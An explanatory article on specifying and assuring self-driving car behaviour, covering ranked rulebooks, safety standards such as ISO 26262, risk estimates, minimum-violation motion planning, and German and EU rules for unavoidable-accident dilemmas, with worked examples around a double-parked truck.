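# Priority rules, safety standards and safety cases for self-driving cars and other autonomous systems

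## What are priority rules, safety standards and safety cases?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver while it is active. Before an ADS carries passengers, people have to decide how it should behave and whether it is safe enough. A developer can specify much of its behaviour with priority rules, an explicit list of requirements ranked by importance. When two requirements conflict, the lower-ranked one gives way. To judge safety, engineers mostly use older tools. Safety standards specify how a company should design, build and check a product. Risk assessment estimates numerically how often the product will hurt people and how badly. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use.

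### A blocked lane

A self-driving car cannot always obey every rule of the road at once. Suppose a delivery truck has double-parked on a two-way city street and fills its lane, with a self-driving car waiting behind it. The center line is solid, so drivers may not cross it to pass, and a cyclist is coming the other way. Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks*, a promotional page from a car-technology company that developed one system of priority rules, uses a similar truck as an example of this problem.

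An engineer who writes a priority order has to decide which requirement yields when two conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposed the rulebook, a set of rules with an order of priority. In one of its examples, which is similar to this street, a car is moving too fast to stop for an obstacle. It crosses a double solid line because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line. If a cyclist is in the other lane, the same ranking keeps the car in its lane until the cyclist has passed. But the collision rule can't get a stationary car moving again, because the car avoids a collision by waiting. The engineer has to add a rule such as "make progress" and rank it above the solid line rule, or the car will wait until the truck driver returns.

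A functional safety engineer worries about what happens if the steering controller fails while the car is halfway across the line. Functional safety, the subject of the international standard ISO 26262, means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. It doesn't cover whether the car should have crossed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers cases where the car works exactly as built but still isn't good enough for the situation, for instance because low sun keeps the camera from detecting the cyclist.

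The risk analyst wants to know how often scenes like this end in injury. In an invented example, the car meets a blocked lane and an oncoming cyclist once every 1,000 kilometres, fails to notice the cyclist in one of 100,000 such scenes, and injures somebody in half of those failures. That works out to one injury per 200 million kilometres. A fleet that drives 100 million kilometres a year would cause about one injury every two years, but the calculation can't determine whether that rate is acceptable.

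Finally, the safety case explains why anyone should believe these answers. Its readers may include a court. A company whose cars operate on open roads must expect incidents, as *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out, and to be ready for liability claims it needs a defensible case that it has reduced the remaining risk to a level society accepts. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) ties the safety case to an intended use "in a specific operational context", so a good argument about one city's streets doesn't automatically apply to another's.

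### How an automated driving system works

Many cars that steer and brake for themselves have no ADS. According to a regulatory text on EUR-Lex, the database of EU law, driver assistance supports a driver who must keep supervising the car and the road, and only an ADS may let the driver disengage from driving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, assigns steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling to the ADS, but not strategic choices such as the destination. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), lists "deciding whether to overtake a vehicle or change lanes" among the system's functions, so the ADS makes the decision behind the truck.

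The machine reaches it in three steps, starting with perception. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data, and software turns the data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Besides detecting a large vehicle eight metres ahead, the car has to work out whether the truck is parked or waiting in traffic. Digital Trends' *How GM's Cruise self-driving cars navigate around double-parked vehicles* describes how prototypes from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving division, used cues such as hazard lights to do this.

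The next step is predicting. The cyclist may keep going, slow down or swerve, and the truck driver may step out into the road. The system estimates how likely each of these is. The last step is planning, in which the software compares possible paths and speeds, picks one and sends it to the brakes, engine and steering. A priority order applies in this step, and it can rank the options using only the information from perceiving and predicting. If the camera has missed a cyclist, the ranking cannot take that cyclist into account.

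Some developers train a single network to do most of this at once. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) instead divides the system into sensing, understanding, decision and action. However the system is divided, much of its perception relies on components that are trained rather than programmed in the ordinary way.

A programmer can write a rule such as "if the light is red, stop", but nobody can write out what a cyclist looks like in all lighting, from every angle and half hidden by a truck. So developers show a neural network a very large number of labelled images, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels well enough. The result is a huge table of numbers with no line that defines a cyclist, so an engineer can't check the component line by line against a description of what it should do.

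Burton and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an invented example. In one video frame, a network gives a patch of the image an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which a human could not tell from the first, it gives the same patch a 26% probability of being a pedestrian and a 67% probability of being a road sign. Burton and colleagues argue that developers who turn to machine learning because a behaviour is hard to specify in words meet the same difficulty later, when they have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches what people intended.

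What people intend is itself vague. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) uses the example of driving from York to London. This goal leaves nearly everything open, but people have no difficulty with it because they fill in the details on the way. A machine making the journey has to fill in those details too, including what to do about a truck that its instructions didn't mention.

### Hazard, risk and the operational design domain

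Safety engineers use some everyday words in narrow senses. The Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어* reproduces ISO 26262's definition of *harm* as physical injury or damage to people's health. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a car on the wrong side of a solid line with a cyclist approaching. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, but this definition gives no rule for deciding whether a bruise every month is worse than a death every century.

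ISO 26262 defines "hazard" even more narrowly, covering only dangers caused by malfunctioning behaviour. This excludes the danger from a camera that works as built but fails to detect a cyclist. The European Commission's 2022 regulation covers such cases under a separate heading, "operational safety", along with fog, shadows and foreseeable mistakes by other road users.

Under the same regulation, a risk is *unreasonable* if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, so the risk does not have to be zero. Applying this definition requires knowing how safely humans drive on the same roads.

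An ADS's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developers designed it to work. Standardland's dictionary entry *ODD* gives the examples of a system that drives only in slow traffic on access-controlled freeways in fair weather, and one that drives only inside a mapped area, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. Under guidance from the University of York, the vehicle must drive safely inside its ODD, detect when the conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state, either by handing over to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk.

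A small ODD makes everything easier to check, but it also makes the product less useful, as Burton and colleagues note. Even an ODD limited to daylight, fair weather and well-mapped streets will include double-parked trucks.

### Specification, verification and validation

A *specification* is the document that engineers build from, which states explicitly what a system must do. *Verification* means showing that the system meets the specification. *Validation* means showing that both the specification and the system built to it are adequate for real use.

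Here is another invented example of the difference. A specification requires the car to detect an oncoming cyclist at 60 metres in daylight. Engineers run the tests, and the car detects the cyclist at 60 metres every time, so verification succeeds. But if the car pulls out around the truck at 30 kilometres per hour and needs 40 metres of road to get past and back into its lane, the manoeuvre takes 4.8 seconds. A cyclist riding at 20 kilometres per hour covers about 27 metres in that time. The car would therefore have to see the cyclist at 67 metres, not 60, to be sure of getting back in time. The car meets the specification, but the required distance is too short, and engineers could have discovered that only through validation.

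Burton and colleagues describe the dominating challenge for automated driving as deriving and validating adequate safety requirements, then demonstrating that the system will fulfil them in all feasible situations. These include situations that human drivers used to handle without any written requirement.

### Specifying conduct and assuring safety

The rules in a priority order concern behaviour. Censi and colleagues limit theirs to actions and outcomes that an outsider could measure, and exclude the software's internal states. For example, someone on the pavement with a video camera could check the rule "Stay at least 1.5 metres from a cyclist".

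Much of a safety standard concerns things that can't be seen by watching the car drive. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, separates technical requirements on the product from requirements on the development process, which are meant to demonstrate that the organisation is capable of functional safety. A technical requirement might call for a second brake controller that takes over when the main one fails. A process requirement might call for an engineer from outside the project to review the analysis of hazards. An auditor can check that review from the company's records, without testing the car. The review doesn't cover driving decisions such as when to cross a solid line, which need separate rules.

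Regulators require automated vehicles to follow specific driving rules and manufacturers to show that the vehicles are safe, sometimes in the same regulation. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) takes its examples from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. One clause specifies the distance to keep from the vehicle ahead, so a tester can mark each test run as a pass or a fail. Another requires that the system cause no collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Passing a list of tests isn't enough to establish this, so the manufacturer must also make an argument supported by quantified evidence. According to UN News (2026), the global rules on automated driving of June 2026 similarly require manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems comply with traffic rules and pose no unreasonable risk.

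A car can manage one of these and fail at the other. Suppose the car behind the truck has a flawless priority order, with collisions at the top, but its camera misses the cyclist. The planner applies the ranking correctly, finds that crossing the line would hit nobody it has detected, and sends the car into the cyclist's path. Another car might have superb perception but cross solid lines whenever the road is clear, simply to save time. It may go 200 million kilometres without hurting anyone while breaking traffic law every day. Its low risk figure justifies those crossings only to someone who has already decided that the line doesn't matter.

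Censi and colleagues don't present the rulebook as a proof of safety. They say in a footnote that their account leaves out the extensive verification and validation that safety-critical rules need. The dispute is about how much of that work a good priority order could replace. Supporters can point out that a written order lets the public read the rules and object to them before a crash, and gives engineers an exact standard for checking a planner. Sceptics can answer that most of what might go wrong behind the truck (an unseen cyclist, a misread truck, failed steering) happens outside the planner, where reordering the rules wouldn't help. On this street, the sceptics have the stronger argument about the cyclist's safety. But they still need to explain how to decide whether the car may cross the solid line, since an injury rate doesn't settle that.

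## How does an order of priority decide what a car does?

The best-known priority order for machines comes from Isaac Asimov's 1942 short story "Runaround", in which robots follow three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. So a robot refuses an order to hurt a person, but obeys an order to walk into a fire as long as no human is harmed as a result.

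Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the laws as a model for driving. They kept human life at the top but dropped the word "harm", because a car would have to predict injuries in order to obey it. Its sensors may not show which way a cyclist is facing, let alone how badly a crash would hurt her. A collision is much easier to define. Their order for driving is:

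1. Do not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. Do not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding it would break rule 1.
3. Do not collide with any other object, unless avoiding it would break rule 1 or 2.
4. Obey traffic law, unless obeying it would break one of the rules above.

Under this order of priority, if a child runs out and the car can avoid the child only by crossing a double yellow line, it crosses the line. It also hits a hedge or an oncoming car if that is the only way to avoid the child, however many people are in the other car and even if the child would have escaped with a bruise. *Autonomes Fahren*, a volume that includes the same chapter, contains a defence of such results on the grounds that unavoidable collisions should be very rare and society might accept some bad outcomes in return for a clear rule. Gerdes later looked for the answer in traffic law as courts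 interpret it, according to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*.

The list also leaves a lot undefined. If the car must hit one of two pedestrians, both options break rule 1 and no lower rule distinguishes between them. Worse, if a collision with a cyclist is unavoidable, the literal wording gives the car no reason to brake, since a collision at 10 km/h breaks rule 1 just as one at 60 km/h does. The list also doesn't require the car to drive anywhere, so a car that stays parked in its garage obeys all four rules.

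### Rules as scores

The braking problem disappears if a rule measures how badly the car breaks it. In the rulebook of Censi and colleagues, a rule is a function *r* that takes a complete course of events *x*, including the movements of everybody else on the road, and returns a non-negative number *r(x)*. Zero means full compliance, and a larger number means a worse violation.

The simplest scoring function for a 45 km/h speed limit gives 0 if the car stays below the limit and 1 if it doesn't. But once a car has gone slightly over the limit for a good reason, speeding up to 80 km/h doesn't worsen its score. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time the car spends above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess over the limit.

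These two measures can disagree. Suppose the limit is 45 km/h, and one path takes the car over it for 3 seconds, with a peak of 60 km/h, while another takes it over for 10 seconds, with a peak of 48 km/h. If the score is the time over the limit, the first path is better because it scores 3 and the second scores 10. If that time is multiplied by the peak excess speed, the second path is better because it scores 30 and the first scores 45. Changing the speed limit's rank among the rules can't resolve this, because both paths break the same rule. Much of the car's behavior therefore depends on the scoring functions, which are harder for the public to understand than the ranking.

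Censi and colleagues suggest scoring a collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body. Braking then improves the score substantially even when the car can't avoid the collision, because a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed.

Rulebooks also use no concept of infeasibility. This differs from common practice in control engineering, where, as Gerdes and Thornton explain, an engineer can write a rule as a constraint that excludes every path that breaks it. If every path breaks at least one constraint, the mathematical problem has no solution, but the car is still moving and needs a command for its brakes. The usual fix is a slack variable, which lets the car break the constraint at a very large penalty. In a rulebook, every outcome stays available with its scores, and the car takes the least bad one.

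Ruling out manoeuvres in advance can leave a car stuck even when nobody is in danger. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a planner that retrieves the traffic rules for a scene and disables the manoeuvres that violate them. In a no-passing zone it disables lane changes for overtaking, so a car behind a double-parked truck would wait.

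### Comparing two outcomes

The engineer then ranks the rules. A rulebook uses a *preorder*, which lets the engineer place one rule above another, give two rules equal rank, or leave a pair unranked. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists equal rank and no rank as separate relations. The ranking also has to be consistent, so if rule A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C.

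Censi and colleagues use this ranking of rules to rank outcomes. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule on which *x* scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which *x* scores better. In symbols, *x* ≲ *y* when, for every rule *r* with *r(x)* > *r(y)*, there is a higher-ranked rule *r′* with *r′(x)* < *r′(y)*.

If this holds in one direction only, one outcome is strictly better. If it holds in both directions, the two outcomes have identical scores on every rule. If it holds in neither direction, the rulebook doesn't rank the pair. When the rules form a single line from top to bottom, the definition reduces to lexicographic (dictionary) order, in which a lower rule counts only when all higher rules are tied.

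For example, Censi and colleagues consider a car with an obstacle ahead in its lane and four possible paths. On path *a*, the car stops at the obstacle. On *b*, it squeezes past without leaving its lane. On *c*, it crosses the lane boundary and leaves enough room, and on *d* it does the same but takes a longer route. A score of 1 means the path breaks the rule.

| Path | Blockage | Lane keeping | Obstacle clearance | Path length |
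|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 0 | third shortest |
| *d* | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rulebook ranks blockage highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and obstacle clearance rank between those two, and neither has priority over the other.

Path *b* is better than *a* because it is worse only on length and better on blockage, which ranks higher. Paths *c* and *d* beat *a* in the same way, since blockage outranks both lane keeping and length. Path *c* also beats *d*, because it is shorter and they tie on everything else.

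Path *b* does worse than path *c* on clearance. Only a better score on a higher rule could make up for that, and the only rule above clearance is blockage, where both score 0. Path *b* does better on lane keeping, but lane keeping isn't above clearance. Path *c*, in turn, does worse on lane keeping and doesn't do better on any higher rule. So neither path is at least as good as the other, and the same is true of *b* and *d*.

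A planner that follows this rulebook may take *b* or *c*, but not *a* or *d*, because each of those has a better alternative. Censi and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage, since a specification can leave open the details that its writers don't care about. That seems right for two equally comfortable routes, but less so here, where one car squeezes past an obstacle and another moves into the next lane.

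One more priority, between lane keeping and clearance, is enough to rank all four. The order from best to worst is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a* if lane keeping ranks above clearance, and *c*, *d*, *b*, *a* if clearance ranks above lane keeping. Censi and colleagues tried both versions on the planner of their research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle in the way. The planned path stayed inside the lane but passed too close to the vehicle when lane keeping came first, and crossed the lane boundary when clearance came first.

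### Collisions and fault

The ranking can also distinguish collisions by who is at fault. Suppose the car can't stop for an obstacle in its lane, and swerving would take it into an oncoming vehicle. Censi and colleagues write one rule for collisions in which the car would be at fault and another for collisions that somebody else causes, and they rank the at-fault rule higher. They say this captures the concept behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances and proper responses.

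The test fed the planner false data showing that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared. It needed nearly 13 metres to stop, so it could not have avoided a collision even if the other vehicles had been standing still. The score for a collision was the car's expected speed at impact.

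With a single rule for all collisions, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more distance for braking. With two rules, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the direction of traffic. This second crash was faster, at about 4 metres per second (15 km/h) by a rough calculation from the same figures, but the car was not at fault. In this test, the planner's choice depended entirely on whether the engineers had ranked the slower crash or the blameless one first.

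### Adding to a rulebook without undoing it

The production code that Censi and colleagues describe had about 15 rules. They estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including one against scaring farm animals, would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. Developers will have to write such a list in stages, because 200 rules make 19,900 pairs, any of which might conflict on some street.

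They therefore define three ways to extend a rulebook. An engineer may add a priority between two unranked rules, as in the obstacle example. The engineer may also merge two rules of equal rank into one, provided the merged score rises whenever either original score rises, for example by adding the two scores with positive weights. Finally, the engineer may add a new rule below all the existing ones.

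Their theorem guarantees that if *x* was strictly better than *y* before one of these steps, it is still strictly better afterwards. New preferences may appear between outcomes that were tied or had no order. In the obstacle example, *b* still beats *a*, *c* still beats *d*, and *d* still beats *a* in both completed orders.

A public authority could therefore fix a few priorities at the top, and each manufacturer could fill in the rest without overturning them. The theorem doesn't show that the original priorities were wise, and it doesn't cover a new rule in the middle of the list. Suppose a city marks out a restricted area that path *c* crosses and path *d* avoids. If the engineer adds a rule against entering it and ranks that rule above path length, *d* may now rank above *c*, although *c* used to rank higher. New traffic laws will often belong in the middle, so engineers will often have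 to recheck old preferences.

### Strict orders and weighted sums

The more common way to settle conflicts is to add everything up. Gerdes and Thornton give the example of a steering controller that minimises

J = C₁ × (sum of squared distances from the desired path) + C₂ × (sum of changes in steering angle).

Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car stray further from its path, and lowering it does the opposite. This is a sensible way to trade smoothness against accuracy, but it works badly for collisions, because with any finite collision weight, a large enough gain in smoothness can outweigh a crash. An engineer can make the collision weight a million times larger than the others, but Gerdes and Thornton warn that such large differences between weights can make the calculation numerically unstable and produce rapidly changing commands or extreme actions.

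Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, add that good weights vary a lot between scenarios. They also point out that a weighted sum can miss some reasonable compromises whatever the weights. For example, if three paths score (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0) on two rules, where lower is better, no positive weights make the second path win, even though neither of the others beats it on both rules. A strict order would never choose the second path either, so this weakness of weighted sums is not an argument for strict orders.

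Under a strict order, no amount of comfort can make up for a collision, and nobody has to tune a weight to ensure this. But a strict order is also extremely sensitive to small differences. In an example from Halder and colleagues, one path scores 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower rule, while another scores 3.006 and 2. The strict order ranks the first path ahead because its score on the higher rule is 0.001 lower, a difference that could easily be measurement noise, even though the second path does far better on the lower rule.

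A strict order also poses a mathematical problem, because most optimisation software minimises a single number, and in general no formula can turn a strict order over continuous scores into a single number. Suppose such a formula existed. The outcomes (3.005, 0) and (3.005, 1) would need different values, with a gap between them. Every other possible score on the higher rule would need its own gap, and no two gaps could overlap. But every gap contains a fraction, and there are more real numbers than fractions, so the gaps can't all fit.

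Halder and colleagues avoid both problems by sorting scores into a few levels. Speeds 0.5 and 1 km/h over the limit might fall in the same level, and a speed 10 km/h over in a higher one. They then give each rule its own block of binary digits in one large number, with the most important rule in the leading digits.

In the paper's example, a broken-down vehicle is in the lane, a case similar to the double-parked truck. Avoiding collisions ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third. The planner multiplies the collision level by 32, the progress level by 4 and the lane level by 1, then adds the results. A path that passes the vehicle and returns to its lane has levels 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 5. One that stays in lane and makes little progress has levels 0, 5 and 0, for a total of 20. A path with a collision has levels 1, 4 and 0, for a total of 48.

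The strict order has turned back into a weighted sum, but a safe one, because the progress level never exceeds 6 and the lane level never exceeds 3. Together they contribute at most 27, which is less than the 32 for a collision. Setting the levels again requires some judgement, however, because lane keeping decides between two paths in the same progress level, even if the exact scores would have given the opposite result. Collisions also have only one level of violation in this example, so a scrape and a head-on crash count the same. Censi and colleagues scored the energy of an impact to avoid this defect. Adding more levels would fix it, but would also restore some of the sensitivity that the levels were meant to remove.

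### How a planner searches

The obstacle example was easy partly because somebody had already drawn the four paths. A real car has to choose from infinitely many paths in a fraction of a second.

The general method is *minimum-violation planning*. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013), a robot is given tasks and rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "always stay in the right lane". When no path satisfies all of them, the planner looks for one that temporarily breaks less important rules to keep the most important ones. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the aim as "formally justifiable violation" of rules that can't all hold at once.

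*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) describes a planner that samples possible motions of the car and builds them into a finite network of states and timed moves. A weighted automaton checks each path through the network against the rules and measures how unsafe the path is. The planner can then search for the path with the least violation, much as a navigation app searches for the shortest route.

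Another method takes the rules one at a time from the top. The planner finds the lowest possible score on the highest rule, holds that score fixed, then minimises the score on the next rule among the paths that remain. With lane keeping above clearance in the obstacle example, the blockage rule eliminates *a*, the lane rule eliminates *c* and *d*, and *b* is left. Halder and colleagues note that this method needs a separate optimisation for every rule, each with more constraints than the one before, which takes a lot of computation when the scores are complicated to calculate.

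Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, start by relaxing the lowest-priority rules instead. They require any two rules to be either ranked or equal in priority, which sorts the rules into ordered classes. The planner first tries to satisfy every rule. If it can't, it relaxes the lowest class, then only the second lowest, then both together, and only after that the third. With a dozen classes there could be as many as 4,096 combinations to try, though the paper's examples needed only two or three attempts.

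The planner enforces the unrelaxed rules with *control barrier functions*. Suppose the car must stay at least 1 metre from a parked vehicle, and let *b* be the distance minus 1 metre, so that the car obeys the rule as long as *b* is not negative. A simple barrier condition is that *b* may never shrink faster than some constant times *b*. The closer the car gets to the limit, the more slowly it may approach, and a car that starts on the right side of the limit stays there. At each time step the condition is linear in the commands for steering and acceleration, so a computer can find the best permitted command by solving a small, standard optimisation problem. To relax the rule, the planner lets the car violate the condition but applies a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. When it relaxes several classes at once, it adds these penalties together with larger weights for higher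 classes, so the method still relies on weights when the car has to break more than one rule.

In one simulated scene, a parked vehicle is in the car's lane, another vehicle is moving in the next lane and two pedestrians are nearby, one of whom has just got out of the parked vehicle. Minimum speed is the lowest-ranked rule, and lane keeping ranks above it. The planner can't satisfy every rule, so it relaxes minimum speed, and the car stops behind the parked vehicle and stays there. By the planner's standard this is an excellent solution, because it satisfies every other rule.

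Xiao and colleagues call this undesirable. To get the car moving, they manually relaxed the lane-keeping rule, contrary to their own ranking, and the car went round with a small lane violation. They propose adding a "reach goal" rule above lane keeping, which would serve the same purpose as the "make progress" rule for the car behind the double-parked truck. People noticed that the rule was missing only when they looked at the outcome. Xiao and colleagues describe the completeness of such a rule list as a subject of current research.

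The same method can grade a completed drive. A path passes if the planner can't find a better one, and fails otherwise. In another scene, a hand-drawn path broke only the minimum speed rule, with a score of 0.682. The planner found a path with a better score of 0.539, so the hand-drawn one failed. Assessors can reproduce this test, but a path fails even if the alternative is only slightly better. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a "provisional pass".

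Slow calculation was another limitation. A version that used only what the car could sense within 20 metres took about 0.9 seconds to calculate each step on a desktop computer. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 12 metres in that time. This was research code in Matlab, and Xiao and colleagues expected more powerful solvers to cut the time significantly.

In Halder and colleagues' system, an ordinary planner first looks for a path that satisfies every rule. If it fails, a second program may try to repair its plan. The minimum-violation planner takes over only if both fail. Because its path breaks rules by design, a safety operator or an automated verification system should approve it before the car follows it. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

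## Who decides the rules and their order?

A planner will follow any order its engineers give it. In the obstacle example, the mathematics did not determine whether lane keeping or clearance should come first, so the engineers chose the order themselves. They could instead take the rules and their order from traffic law, an ethics committee, a public survey, or people who have compared examples of driving.

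### Traffic law

The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires an ADS to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it drives, but legislators wrote those rules for human drivers. German law, for example, requires a "sufficient" distance from the vehicle ahead, which is too vague for a computer to check.

Manas and colleagues, who surveyed attempts to turn traffic law into logic, describe how Maierhofer and colleagues handled this provision. They worked with legal experts, and drew on court interpretations and on the German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading. In signal temporal logic, which makes statements about measured quantities over time, a simple version of the rule of thumb would be

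G ( d(t) ≥ v(t) / 2 )

Here G means "at every moment", d(t) is the gap in metres and v(t) is the car's speed in km/h. The rule's score could be the gap's largest shortfall at any moment. At 100 km/h the car needs a gap of 50 metres, so a gap of 46 metres scores 4.

The translator has already made a legal decision by choosing this threshold. A gap in metres equal to half the speedometer reading in km/h is always 1.8 seconds of travel. Another common threshold is 2 seconds. At 100 km/h, the first requires 50 metres and the second about 56, so a car following at 52 metres meets only the first.

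"At every moment" causes more trouble. Suppose a self-driving car is doing 100 km/h and another driver, at the same speed, cuts in 30 metres ahead. The self-driving car has now broken the rule without doing anything. The translator can add a grace period of a few seconds for the car to restore the gap, but the word "sufficient" doesn't specify how long it should be. If the other driver holds a steady speed, a grace period of five seconds requires gentle braking of about 0.9 metres per second squared, while one second requires 8.7, which is close to an emergency stop.

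Some translators take their numbers from what people do. According to Manas and colleagues, Yu and colleagues analysed hundreds of lane changes to find how far sideways a car typically moves before it interferes with others. McLachlan and colleagues allowed cars to exceed speed limits by 5%, to match what the police tolerate. Using normal behaviour to interpret a vague word is reasonable, since courts also judge drivers partly by what is normal. But speed limits aren't vague, and the European regulation requires an ADS to respect them, so normal behaviour is a poor guide to interpreting them.

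The exceptions in a traffic code are its most useful parts for deciding which rules take priority. Manas and Paschke built a system with base rules and layers of exceptions. One base rule forbids crossing a solid line, and an exception allows it "to bypass a stalled vehicle if done with caution". This nearly solves the problem of the double-parked truck, but somebody still has to decide whether a truck counts as stalled while its driver delivers a parcel, and what "caution" means in metres and seconds.

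Manas and colleagues find that most projects cover only some traffic rules, such as those for highway driving or basic traffic signals. They call encoding even one jurisdiction's full traffic code "daunting". Rare combinations of rules may expose gaps, and the number of combinations grows too fast to check them all. A car that crosses a border also has to switch rules, such as those on turning right at a red light. A large language model could interpret the local code directly, but it might invent a rule or misread an exception, and engineers can't yet verify such models formally. In a more cautious method, legal experts write the rules in restricted English, and software converts them into logic in a fixed way.

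Translating the law more accurately won't resolve one of the survey's open problems, which is whether a car should break a minor rule to show its intentions. Human drivers expect some assertiveness at a four-way stop. A car that never edges forward may sit there forever, but edging forward too early can be a violation. The law's text can't settle the question because it is about how much weight the law should have.

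### Ethics commissions and statutes

Traffic law gives even less guidance when every available path hurts somebody. Courts have usually dealt with such cases afterwards. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can't stop in time and can only choose whom to hit, and concluded that a court should "certainly not" punish him. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, warns against applying such answers to software. Kohler was deciding whether to excuse one person after an emergency, whereas a lawmaker has to decide in advance what every car should do.

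Germany appointed an Ethics Commission on such questions in 2016, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. Rule 7 of its 2017 report puts protecting human life above preventing damage to animals or property. If an accident is unavoidable, Rule 9 forbids any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims, which means sacrificing one person to save several. But under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

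These statements are hard to reconcile, and the commission admitted that its members had not agreed. As Kirchmair recounts, the commission cites a Constitutional Court judgment on hijacked aircraft, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. It then argues that a programmer, unlike someone deciding whether to shoot down a plane, doesn't know who the victims will be. On this argument, if the programming lowers everyone's risk equally, even its eventual victims had an interest in it beforehand. In the next paragraph of its report, the commission refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person for several, but in the one after that it suggests that minimising harm might be permissible when several people are already in immediate danger.

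The German parliament adopted the parts that were easy to agree on. Since 2021, section 1e of the Road Traffic Act has required an autonomous vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- Its design serves to avoid and reduce harm.
- If the car must damage one legally protected interest or another, the system takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
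- If harm to human life is unavoidable whichever way the car goes, the system gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

In rulebook terms, the act sets an incomplete order. It ranks life above property and an old pedestrian equal to a young one, but it does not rank harm to one pedestrian against harm to five.

A 2022 decree filled a different gap by forbidding a self-driving car to rank the lives of people outside it below those of its occupants. People now call this the "Mercedes rule" because a Mercedes representative said in 2016 that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety first.

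Annex II of the European Commission's regulation, as adopted in 2022, has similar clauses. An ADS must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If a risk to human life is unavoidable, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics or rank people outside the vehicle below those inside. Under another clause, the system should take the vulnerability of road users into account, which clearly allows extra care around cyclists. But old people are also more vulnerable than young adults, and age is a personal characteristic, so the two clauses could conflict. The annex has no explicit rule about larger and smaller groups either.

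Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, argue that the German act doesn't handle unavoidable accidents well. Lütge had been a member of the Ethics Commission. They object that the act doesn't define "personal characteristics", so a developer can't tell whether a car may be programmed to hit a jaywalker rather than someone who is obeying the law. They also want a clear statement on whether the number of people at risk should count. They didn't think the matter was urgent yet, because the act covered few vehicles in limited areas, but that may change. An EU amendment of March 2026 lifted limits on how many vehicles authorities can approve, though Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) presents this mainly as a step for automated valet parking.

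In Rule 8, the commission defends leaving such cases open. It argues that a choice between one life and another depends on the actual situation, so nobody can standardise it or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. A group of experts advising the European Commission took a similar position in 2020. They noted that it may be difficult to switch a car from its normal risk minimisation to a special procedure for dilemmas. They declined to prescribe a solution and called for public involvement. Kirchmair adds a technical reason for caution. Software may be able to count the people on each path, but it probably cannot yet predict who would suffer life-threatening injuries, so a car mostly compares probabilities of harm.

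These are good reasons not to write a statute on choosing between people by who they are, such as a doctor or a grandmother. They are weaker reasons for leaving out the number of people at risk, because a car in an emergency will do something even if the statute doesn't cover the case, and Kirchmair argues that the manufacturer will then decide what it does.

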